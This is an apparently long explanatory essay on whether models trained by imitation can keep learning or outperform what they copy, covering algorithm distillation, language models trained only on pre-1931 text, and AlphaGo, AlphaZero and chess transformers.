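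### Eighty-one squares

In Dark Room, the inference is simple enough to do by hand. Before the first move, each of the 81 squares has a probability of about 1.2% of being the goal. Suppose the agent visits 30 squares in its first two episodes without a reward. The probabilities of those squares drop to zero, and the probability of each of the other 51 rises to about 2%. When the agent then steps on a square and receives a reward, that square's probability rises to 100%. All other terms in the sum become zero, leaving only the behaviour of a source learner whose goal is there. Late in its training, that learner walked straight to the goal, which is at most eight steps from the centre.

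An early critic of the paper concluded that a much simpler rule could explain the result: return to wherever the last reward came from, and wander if there has been none. A transformer that follows this rule improves after its first success, so its average scores look like those of a learning algorithm. But it has learned only which of 81 squares is the goal, which is about 6.3 bits of information. Locating both a key and a door takes 12.7 bits. A DQN that learns Breakout has to discover how the ball moves, how to return it, and which ways of breaking the wall score best.

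The rule also explains why the transformer trained on experts failed. Experts in the records always reached the goal, so the transformer had no examples of what to do after an episode without reward. Laskin and colleagues give a similar explanation. When they started both transformers with episodes from a half-trained learner, the one trained on experts stayed at about that learner's level, while the one trained on learning histories improved to nearly optimal performance.

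Some of their other results fit the critic's reading. The transformer needed a context of only two to four episodes to learn near-optimally, which is about enough to hold a recent success. It also needed training on a good part of the family of tasks. In Key-to-Door, transformers trained on 18 or fewer tasks did not improve on new ones, and the best were trained on 1,212 or 2,424, roughly a fifth or two fifths of all possible tasks.

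A test with slot machines is harder to explain this way. The transformer copied a standard method of choosing among ten machines with unknown payouts. The better machines nearly always had odd numbers in training and even numbers in the test. The transformer still did nearly as well as the method it had copied, so it had not just memorised where rewards tend to be. RL² did well on the training distribution but could not adapt to the switch. But as in the toy experiment with a recurrent network, the copied method requires very little memory.

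The critic suggested a harder test, in which a transformer trained on Dark Room would have to learn a different kind of task in context, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes. Laskin and colleagues tested each transformer only on new tasks from the family it had trained on.

### Longer histories and harder tasks

A context of a few episodes is enough for Dark Room but not for tasks in which an agent has to build up knowledge slowly. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues tried to fix this with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation. It adds a second transformer that compresses older history into a small set of vectors and updates them each time the context fills up. The first transformer chooses actions from this summary and the most recent steps. In Dark Room, the summary has 15 entries and the context holds 25 steps.

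Their clearest experiment uses slot machines again. The source learner tries each machine once and after that always picks the machine with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_a}}$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average payout of machine $a$ so far and $N_a$ is the number of times the learner has tried it. A machine that has averaged 0.6 over 25 tries scores 0.8. One that has averaged 0.5 over four tries scores 1.0, so the learner tries that one next, because it still knows little about it. Ma and colleagues recorded 50 such choices, then a stretch of meaningless actions with no reward, then 50 more choices among the same machines. All the transformers trained on records with an interruption of 50 steps.

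With no interruption, every transformer matched the source. With a 50-step interruption, a transformer with a short context lost what it had learned and had to explore again. A transformer with a long context handled 50 steps but did much worse at 100 and 200. The version with the compressed summary kept up with the source at both 100 and 200 steps, although neither length had occurred in training.

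The transformer with the long context failed even though its context held the whole history. Even with an interruption of 200 steps, the history is 300 steps, or 900 tokens, which is exactly what the context could hold. But the training records were only 450 tokens long, so the transformer had never learned to use the later positions. Having the entire history in context was not enough for it to keep learning for longer than its training had covered.

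*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) applied algorithm distillation to simulated robots. Mamba is a recurrent architecture whose computation grows in proportion to the length of its input, while a transformer's attention computation grows with the square of that length. Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size on four tasks, including one where a robot arm must push an object to an unknown place and one where a four-legged robot must run in an unknown direction. Longer contexts usually helped on the harder tasks. In one of these, where a running robot has to find the right speed, the imitating model learned only when its context covered the whole history of the agent it imitated, with only every eighth episode included. The model came close to that agent's final score on the easiest task, reaching for a hidden target with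 a two-jointed arm, but fell short on the other three.

An agent with a longer memory must also judge when old evidence no longer applies. If the goal in Dark Room moved after the hundredth episode, every earlier reward in the context would point to the wrong square. Run and Ding argue that most evaluations miss this problem because they keep the task fixed while the agent adapts. A continually learning agent would have to notice such changes, and it might need the old evidence again if the goal moved back.

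### Records that end before the source has peaked

In the original experiment, Laskin and colleagues trained each source learner until it had mastered its task. The records therefore contained play as good as anything the copy produced, and the copy could improve by moving towards behaviour it had already seen in similar tasks. This makes the experiment different from Byrnes's Breakout test, in which the records end before the source learner has peaked.

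One experiment in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to Byrnes's test. It divided the source learners' histories into early, middle and late thirds and trained separate transformers on each. Each transformer's score was its average performance over successive episodes, with an expert's performance counting as 1. On the grid games, the transformers trained on the early third never scored above 0.4. Byrnes would expect this result, but it doesn't settle the question. The score compares a transformer with an expert, not with the source learner at the point where the records stop, so a transformer could have improved somewhat past that point and still scored below 0.4. An early record may also contain too little improvement for a transformer to learn what improvement looks like.

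Tarasov and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer on the same records with RL objectives instead of the imitation loss. One version learned to estimate future reward by the DQN rule and, when tested, took the action with the highest estimate. On early records from Key-to-Door, it scored 0.41 after training on 250 tasks, 0.61 after 500 and 0.63 after 1,000. Both kinds of transformer had frozen weights when tested, so these results provide the comparison missing from Byrnes's thought experiment, and the objective clearly mattered in this case. Early records are full of wandering, with an occasional lucky success. The imitation loss trains a transformer to reproduce the wandering as often as it appears in the records, while the DQN rule raises the estimates for the steps that led to the success.

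The advantage held on average across more than 150 sets of records. On new tasks in the grid games, the plain DQN objective beat imitation by about 17%. Conservative Q-learning, which adds a term that keeps the estimates low for actions missing from the records, beat imitation by about 29%. In XLand-MiniGrid, a harder grid world with many sets of rules, transformers trained on a small collection of early histories scored 0.22 with imitation and between 0.40 and 0.46 with the RL objectives. Imitation had earlier scored about 0.4 there, but with a hundred times as much data.

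Imitation did well when the records were good, and it was competitive with the RL objectives on the late thirds of the records when there were many training tasks. On simulated robots, an RL objective without a safeguard did worse than imitation, probably because it overestimated the value of actions that weren't in the records. The version that worked best there has a loss term that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions. So the most reliable objectives in this study combined rewards, to pick out the better actions, with some imitation, to keep the policy near what the source had tried.

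No known published experiment shows a transformer copying a reinforcement learner and then clearly exceeding that learner's best performance. Tarasov and colleagues report two imitation scores above the expert's, 1.06 and 1.11, on a hopping and a walking robot whose weight and other physical properties vary. These margins are small, and a copy can outscore a noisy demonstrator by averaging out its random errors. In the same tests, the copy scored only 0.84 at running at an unknown speed and 0.43 at finding an unknown place. Ma and colleagues let their Dark Room agents play past 50 episodes, the length of the recorded histories, and the scores held up or kept improving, but they do not report whether the agents surpassed the level their source had reached.

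The regression experiment by Huang and colleagues is still the clearest case of a transformer that keeps improving past the point where its training records end, but in that experiment the examples already determined the best answer. Whether the same can happen in games is an open question, mostly because nobody has run the right experiment. It would need records that stop at a known level of skill, a task with a lot left to discover, and a comparison between the transformer and the original agent as that agent continues learning.

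### Learning to search from an expert who never searches

A transformer can learn a strategy its demonstrator never used, even if it does not outperform the demonstrator. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trains a student to find hidden things by copying an expert that already knows where they are. The student attempts the task first, and its history of attempts becomes the context. The expert then performs the same task, and the student trains to predict the expert's actions given that context.

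Their example has three doors, one of which is correct. The expert always walks to the correct door. A student with no history can only learn to pick one at random. In the next round of training, the contexts include an attempt that failed at door A. The expert goes to door B in half of these cases and door C in the other half, so the student learns to try B or C. In the round after that, some contexts include failures at both A and B, and the expert always goes to C. The student has now learned to search by elimination, which the expert never did. This takes two attempts on average, compared with three for picking at random each time.

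The average over tasks from the Dark Room derivation applies here too, except that it uses what an expert would do in each task instead of what a half-trained source learner would do, so the student doesn't copy a beginner's mistakes. Training on the student's own histories also matters. Poddar and colleagues prove that, if the student makes a given average error on its own histories, the gap between it and an ideal version of this strategy grows in proportion to the number of episodes. For a student trained on a fixed set of histories, the gap can grow with the square of that number, because its own attempts lead it into unfamiliar contexts.

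Across 11 test environments, the method earned about twice the returns of the alternatives for the same amount of exploration. On robot tasks, it needed up to a hundred times fewer interactions with the environment than RL. In one simulated task, a robot has to find a peg and insert it into a hole using only a camera on its wrist. The student succeeded about 78% of the time, compared with about 50% for a Claude Opus 5.5 agent that wrote short control programs as it went.

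This weakens the claim that imitation can only reproduce what someone demonstrated, since the search strategy came from combining the student's failures with the expert's answers. But the expert already knew what the student was trying to find, and in some tasks it had acquired its own skill through RL. No such expert would exist for a problem that nobody has solved. The method also can't teach actions that are useful only for gathering information. An expert who knows where the keys are never turns on the light to look for them, so the student has no example of doing so.

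### Training a network to keep what it learned

A record of an agent learning shows what the agent forgot as well as how it improved. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) trained a network without a demonstrator, directly for the abilities a continual learner should have. This is a small version of the proposal at the end of the discussion of Byrnes's essay, in which an outer round of training selects the rule by which a system changes itself while in use.

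Part of their network is a table of weights that changes with each example it reads. The outer training sets only the starting values of this table, which also determine how it will change. In the basic case, the network reads labelled images from task A and then from task B, and the outer training minimises

$$-\log p(A' \mid A) - \log p(B' \mid A, B) - \log p(A' \mid A, B)$$

where $A'$ and $B'$ are the correct labels of new test images from the two tasks, and the terms after the bar are what the network has read by then. The first two terms train it to learn each task when it arrives. The last one trains it to still know task A after learning task B.

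When Irie and colleagues left out the last term, the network learned task B and forgot task A almost completely. Its accuracy on A fell to about 20%, which is chance with five possible labels. The outer training had made the network worse at remembering old tasks as it got better at learning new ones. Learning in context can therefore suffer from catastrophic forgetting, just as ordinary weight updates can. With the last term included, the network kept what it had learned about A. In one test, its accuracy at recognising handwritten digits rose after it learned to recognise photographs of objects.

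All three terms have the same form as the imitation loss. The decision to test the network on old material as well as new changed the outcome. The network then did well on a standard test of five consecutive digit tasks that doesn't allow it to store old examples. After further training on sequences of five tasks, it reached 84.5% in the version where all tasks share the same two labels, compared with 71% for the best hand-designed method tested and 63% for plain gradient descent.

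It did much worse on kinds of task it had not trained on. Irie and colleagues built a version on top of a large pretrained image network and tested it on a shortened sequence of five tasks that used colour photographs, with only two classes per task. It reached 68%, while the leading methods reached 84% or more on the full-length sequence, which is harder. Even when it learned the fifth task alone, it reached only about 68% on that task, so forgetting does not fully explain the low accuracy. They conclude that the outer training needs far more varied data, and note that sequences with many more classes would become very long.

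## Language models trained only on old texts

The games in these experiments give a network few new concepts to learn. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes describes another thought experiment, in which a model must learn a whole field of mathematics. A developer trains a language model on text from before linear algebra existed, or on modern text with linear algebra and everything built on it removed. The developer then freezes the weights, puts linear algebra textbooks in the context, and asks hard questions that the books do not directly answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

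His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, and a sentence about either is gibberish to someone who knows neither. A student gets past this over weeks or months, because her brain changes as she reads. In Byrnes's view, a frozen model has to make sense of the textbook from scratch at every token, and each forward pass has too few steps to do so. Any notes the model has written are just more text that it can't understand. Byrnes thinks adding the notes of Arthur Cayley, who developed the theory of matrices in the 1800s, would not help either.

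One commenter agreed that current models would fail but thought larger ones might succeed. The commenter suggested that a model that had worked out something about matrices could write an explanation suited to its own early layers, and later forward passes could build on it. RL could train the model to write such explanations and to try a different explanation when one doesn't help, though the commenter expected this to be inefficient. Byrnes replied that textbooks are already full of explanations. He doubts that any text could enable a model that had never seen linear algebra to understand eigenvectors in one forward pass.

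Nobody had run the experiment when they argued about it. Like the Breakout test, the experiment is more about frozen weights than imitation, since a developer could also train the model on the same books using the imitation loss.

Coming up with relativity is a harder test because the model would have no textbook that explains it. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel summarizes, without endorsing, Sutton's claim that a language model trained on data from 1900 could not come up with relativity from scratch. A failure would be hard to interpret because almost every physicist alive in 1900 had access to the same literature and did not find relativity either. Any success would also need careful grading, since Hendrik Lorentz had already published early versions of some of the equations.

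### Models with an early cutoff

Several groups have now built models that could take such tests. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest in the published comparisons, Talkie, in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court rulings from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on language understanding and numeracy.

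In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM for about 2.6 passes over 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. A third project, Ranke-4B, has 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens of training text and a choice of training-data cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026).

Luo and colleagues compared several models trained only on old texts with two modern ones on three multiple-choice tests. Two contain school science questions, and the third involves choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25%.

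| Model | Parameters | Training text | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1800–1875 | 30% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | Up to 1900 | 37% | 24% | 32% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1700–1913 | 43% | 28% | 36% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | Up to 1930 | 56% | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | Up to 2019 | 51% | 28% | 49% |
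| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Up to 2025 | 77% | 52% | 66% |

Part of the gap is due to style. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday scenes in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. But most of the old-text models score close to chance on the harder science questions, so it would mean little if they failed to discover relativity.

### Later text that slips in

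A success means little if the model's training data already covered the subject. Levine and colleagues used a program to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Talkie still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier version had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks in their own data to library catalogues, which often date a journal by its first issue. Later volumes of journals founded before 1913 therefore passed the date filter, and TypewriterLM picked up information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from them.

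One check for leaks uses a model to calculate how improbable short descriptions of historical events are, year by year. For the old-text models, the improbability starts to rise around the cutoff, while for a modern model it stays flat. However, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, reports a similar rise in other models of older text, including one whose training collection contained the test work itself. This weakens the rise as evidence against leaks.

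Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain events and date them. The chat version of Talkie gave the correct year and details for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for practically none after it. It passed on 0.9% of the later events under a looser standard that ignored the year. These rates are low, but they concern famous events, and much less leakage could ruin a test of linear algebra. A leaked textbook of 260,000 tokens would be a millionth of Talkie's training text.

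### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

Levine and colleagues tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from examples in the context. They showed each model some Python functions, then asked it to write a new one from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests. The old-text models did far worse than modern models of the same architecture, though they improved slowly with size.

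Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and needed to succeed only once. This rule is generous, since a model with a 2% chance on each attempt would succeed at least once in 87% of cases ($1 - 0.98^{100}$). Even so, the old-text models solved only problems that needed a single line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. For instance, when the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

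Levine and colleagues think this success suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but people had used ciphers of this kind for about two thousand years before 1930. The model applied an old idea in a new notation, which is much less than Byrnes asks for.

Changing the weights had a larger effect. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned Talkie on 100,000 records of agents working on software problems, with the imitation loss on the agents' outputs. The fine-tuned model solved an average of 4.5% (about 20) of 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which requires fixing real faults in open-source programs. The modern twin solved 5.8% (about 26) after the same fine-tuning, so training on web text gave it only a small advantage.

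A model may need hardly any foundation to learn programming if it has enough demonstrations to copy, so Talkie's ability to program may not show that its knowledge of 1930 was a good foundation. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) describes models trained from random weights only on worked answers to mathematics and programming questions. With about 3.2 million mathematics examples, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 43% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 51% on a set of competitive programming problems. Pretrained models that trained on the same answers scored 8 to 20 percentage points higher.

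So imitation can teach a model a subject missing from its earlier training, if the weights change and the demonstrators already know the subject. None of these results required the model to surpass the demonstrators.

### The same subject in context and in the weights

The closest thing to a direct comparison uses new programming languages. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested models on Gleam and MoonBit, whose first stable versions were too recent for most of the models' training data to include much about them. Four modern models solved 59–89% of hard problems in Python and Java but at most 1% in the new languages.

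Giagnorio and colleagues then tried several ways of teaching the languages. Two only added text to the context, either worked examples or relevant passages from the documentation. The others changed the weights by fine-tuning or further pretraining on code from about 2,400 public projects, after removing files that overlapped with the test problems. Further pretraining, which applies the ordinary imitation loss to new text, worked best and brought the scores to around 15%.

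Giagnorio and colleagues used base models, which are poor at following instructions. To correct this, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of its instruction-following version and added the difference to the newly trained weights. The scores rose above 25%. This step added no training on Gleam or MoonBit, so the earlier scores were probably low partly because the models failed to follow the task.

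This supports Byrnes's view that some things are easier to learn in the weights than in the context, but it counts against the idea that such learning needs a reward. The comparison isn't exact. The context methods used instruction-following models, while the further pretraining used base models, one of which was much smaller than its instruction-following counterpart. The context also contained only selected examples or passages, whereas Byrnes's model would have whole textbooks and unlimited time to write about them. Also, a programmer who knows Python already has most of the concepts needed for Gleam.

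This work has made less use of reward. Levine and colleagues trained Talkie on its own responses with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The training was meant to improve Talkie's conversation, not to teach it later science. A modern judge can also pass on modern habits. After such training, an earlier version of Talkie answered in the style of internet lists. If the test were on linear algebra, a judge that knew the subject could leak it through the ratings.

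### Producing something the texts lack

Some experiments test whether a model can produce results newer than its training data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned modern models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and DNA changes that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. They counted an answer as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. The models made some discoveries, and made more when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

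The explanation starts from the imitation loss. Suppose that 1,000 records include 200 facts that each appear once. A standard statistical estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next record holds an unseen fact at about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A model that matches the frequencies in its data must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never read. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume that some of these statements are plausible candidates, each true with probability at most $\beta$, and that the rest are almost all false. They then derive an upper limit on the probability of a discovery:

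$$P(\text{discovery}) \le \beta\,(\hat\mu + \text{calibration error} + \text{sampling error})$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the number of facts that appear once, divided by the number of records. If $\beta$ is 0.5, $\hat\mu$ is 0.2, and the errors are negligible, then at most 10% of the model's outputs will be both new and true. With these values, the model produces at least one false candidate for every true one, so somebody has to test them.

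Imitation alone can therefore produce true statements that nobody showed the model. But these discoveries fit within an existing conceptual framework. The formula of an unknown material uses the same chemical symbols as the known ones, whereas relativity changed what physicists meant by time. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) came closer to testing whether a model can move to a new framework, by training a model with 110 million parameters on texts about Earth-centred astronomy. The model wrote about a moving Earth less often after this training than before. The paper reports no evidence of coherent reasoning towards a Sun-centred system, and leaves open whether a larger model could do so.

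### A test that could settle the question

The amount and quality of the training data limit what we can conclude from any failure so far. The base models that Hassid and colleagues used for comparison were trained on 18 trillion tokens, about 70 times as many as Talkie. Much of the old text is full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate that they can collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT.

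Byrnes's other option, removing one subject from modern text, would allow a much larger model. But linear algebra is part of statistics, quantum mechanics, computer graphics and machine learning, so the developer would have to remove a lot of text and would probably miss some linear algebra.

An experimenter with a good enough base model could copy it and teach each copy the same missing subject in a different way.

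| Method | Weights during learning | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Frozen | Textbooks, plus its own written reasoning and notes |
| Prediction | Changing | The text of the same books |
| Worked solutions | Changing | The books, then an expert's answers to a set of problems |
| RL | Changing | The books, then its own attempts at those problems, with a reward for correct answers |

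The RL copy would need to train on the books first, so that some of its attempts earn a reward. All the copies should get a similar amount of computation, and the modern twin should take the same final test. If the twin fails a question even though its pretraining data covered the subject, the old-text model's failure on that question is uninformative.

The final test should include ordinary exercises and problems that need ideas that are not in the books or the expert's answers. If the context copy fails the exercises and the prediction copy passes them, the obstacle was frozen weights rather than imitation. If all the copies with changing weights pass the exercises but only the RL copy solves the problems that need new ideas, the objective made the difference. Language models rewarded for correct answers produced new mathematics in 2026, but they had been trained on modern literature, so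 their success doesn't show which explanation is right.

Rediscovering relativity would need a different reward, because a grader who knows the theory could leak it to the model. The model could instead be rewarded for matching a measurement from before the cutoff that nobody could yet explain. By 1882, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, which general relativity explains. But a reward for matching that number would not single out relativity, because in 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall matched it by slightly changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity.

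## Go and chess programs that outplay the humans they copied

In board games, it is easy to check whether a learner has overtaken its demonstrators, because the two can play each other. Without using any reward, researchers have trained chess models that outplay all the people they copied. Many people think an imitator cannot do this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with RL, states that a model trained on demonstrations can at best become as good as the demonstrator. DeepMind's Go programs seem to support this view, since they became much stronger after DeepMind stopped using human games. But the later programs also learned by imitation, with their own lookahead search as the demonstrator.

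### What copying contributed to AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. In 2015 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional at the full-sized game. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how they built it in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They first trained a policy network with the ordinary imitation loss on about 30 million positions from games played on an online server by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. In positions outside its training data, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time.

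This network had an Elo rating of 1,517 when it played without looking ahead. On the Elo scale, a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. Crazy Stone, a commercial program ranked 6 dan, was rated 1,929, and the network won only 8% of its games against it. The network was therefore probably weaker than nearly all the players it had copied. It had to predict in a single forward pass the moves that those players had chosen by thinking ahead.

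Most of AlphaGo's strength came from other components:

| Version | Source of the added component | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | Human moves | 1,517 |
| With a search that plays simulated games to the end | The rules of Go, and a faster policy that also copied human moves | 2,416 |
| With a value network as well | The results of 30 million games the program played against itself | 2,890 |

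The second version used no RL. Both of its policies copied people, but its search could play out the consequences of a move and score the final position by the rules. This search added about 900 points. The value network, which estimates who will win from a position, added almost 500 more. The complete program beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

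Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of the policy network by RL, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It beat the original in more than 80% of games. But AlphaGo's search worked better with the original, presumably because people choose from a range of promising moves while RL concentrates on a single best one. The researchers used the RL network to produce the games that trained the value network.

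### The same loss with different targets

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned Go by playing against itself, without using any human games (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

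Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so its loss to AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence about the effect of human games. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel points out that the programs that started from human games were superhuman too. He thinks human data did them no serious harm and just stops helping much at a large enough scale.

For a better comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture and loss formula on human games from the server. Its target in each position was the move the human had made, while AlphaGo Zero's target was the set of move probabilities produced by its own search. The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better, matching 54% of them compared with 49% for the self-trained network. But the self-trained network predicted the winners of the professionals' games better, with a mean squared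 error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. It also overtook the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training.

Both networks used the same loss formula, so the formula cannot explain the difference. Their targets and the amount of data differed. The server collection that trained the first AlphaGo held about 160,000 games, roughly a thirtieth of what AlphaGo Zero played in three days. More human games might have narrowed the gap, but a program that plays itself can always produce more games.

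During training, AlphaGo Zero also discovered several of the corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later it more often played variations that nobody had known. Beginners learn early about "ladders", long chains of forced captures, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

### AlphaZero's loss, term by term

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. For each position, its network outputs a list of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a number $v$, its estimate of the result. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

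$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the network to predict the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the network predicted 0.2, the term is 0.64 after a win and 0.04 after a draw.

The second term trains the network to choose moves. Before each move, the program searches ahead, and $\pi_a$ is the share of the search that went to move $a$. Suppose 75%, 20% and 5% of the search went to three moves, while the network gave them probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%. The term is 1.12, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the network's probabilities equal the search's shares. This is the average imitation loss with AlphaZero's own search as the demonstrator, treated as playing the three moves 75%, 20% and 5% of the time.

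The third term adds a small penalty for large weights, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

This loss has no expected-reward term. It uses the result of the game only as a prediction target, and the policy learns only by copying the search. For the policy to improve, the search has to choose better moves than the network would alone.

AlphaZero's search, called Monte Carlo tree search, runs many short simulations from the current position. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* gives the rule for choosing moves within a simulation, which is to take the move with the highest value of

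$$Q(a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried the move, $Q(a)$ is the average estimate of the positions they reached, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for the move, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the result from there, and the program updates the average for every move that led to it.

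Suppose the network gives move A 30% and move B 60%, but B loses a piece three moves later. After 100 simulations, 60 have started with B and averaged a value of −0.2, and 30 have started with A and averaged 0.1. With $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$, B scores about −0.10 and A about 0.20, so the next simulation starts with A. As this continues, A gets most of the simulations, and the network then learns to prefer it. The correction comes from the rules, which determine the positions that follow B, and from the value estimates, which the network learned from the results of earlier games.

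AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In 100-game matches with a minute per move, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also won 60 of 100 games of Go against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

### A demonstrator that improves with its pupil

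Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently invented nearly the same algorithm and described it in terms of imitation. An "apprentice" network copies an "expert" search, then helps the search improve, and the cycle repeats. If the expert stays fixed, the method reduces to DAgger, which copies an expert's corrections.

They measured the two halves of the cycle separately on the board game Hex. Their first expert was a search that used only the rules of the game. A network trained to copy it won 87 of 162 games against it, so the two were roughly equal. When they used this network to guide the search, the new search beat the old one in 97% of games. Doubling the old search's simulations would have given it a win rate of only 56% against the original. Copying helped by turning the results of slow searches into quick judgements,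 which let the next search concentrate on better moves.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in AlphaGo Zero. After 40 days of training, its network had a rating of 3,055 without search, close to the 3,144 of the complete AlphaGo system that beat Fan Hui. With search, it had a rating of 5,185, so the network still had more to learn from the search.

This makes it hard to draw a sharp line between imitation and RL. AlphaZero's policy is trained with an imitation loss, but the source of its improvement makes it a reinforcement learner, and both research groups call their methods reinforcement learning. Byrnes counts AlphaZero among the real continual learners, which is consistent with his argument because he is concerned with copying a demonstrator outside the system. AlphaZero is a counterexample to the broader claim that a policy trained with an imitation loss cannot keep improving.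 But it doesn't support the idea that copying people is enough, because all of its improvement depended on a search that could find better moves than the network's own.

Such a search is possible in Go and chess because the program knows the rules exactly, can try thousands of continuations at no risk, and always learns who won. Most tasks lack at least one of these conditions, though language models that train on their own filtered answers use a grader in a similar way. AlphaZero also did not carry what it learned from one game to another, though it built new knowledge on old within each. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

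### Chess models that beat every player they copied

Imitators can also outplay people without search or a reward. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next character in written records of online chess games. The models were never shown a board or the rules. Each trained only on games by players rated up to a set limit, which was 1,000 for the first model, 1,300 for the second and 1,500 for the third. The first two reached a rating of about 1,500. That put the first model about 500 points above the best players it learned from, a lead at which a player should score roughly 95% against an opponent.

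They managed this only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. In its usual form, a temperature $\tau$ changes the probabilities to

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities don't change. The policy that goes left at the fork 70% of the time would do so 84% of the time at $\tau = 0.5$, and almost always at $\tau = 0.1$. Zhang and colleagues got their best results with $\tau = 0.001$.

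They also proved that low temperature is necessary in their basic setting, where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. An ideal imitator of $k$ players then gives each move the average of their probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs:

$$R(\text{copy}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{player}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{player}_i)$$

If three players find the right move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a program trained to imitate all three equally finds it 60% of the time. At a low sampling temperature, it instead plays the move with the highest average probability, which amounts to a vote among the players.

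Votes can be much more accurate than voters. Imagine 101 players who each choose between two moves, independently of one another, and are each right 60% of the time. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

A model that copies human players at temperature $\tau = 1$ picks the right move 60% of the time. A model trained on the same moves with the same loss is right about 98% of the time if it always picks the players' most common move.

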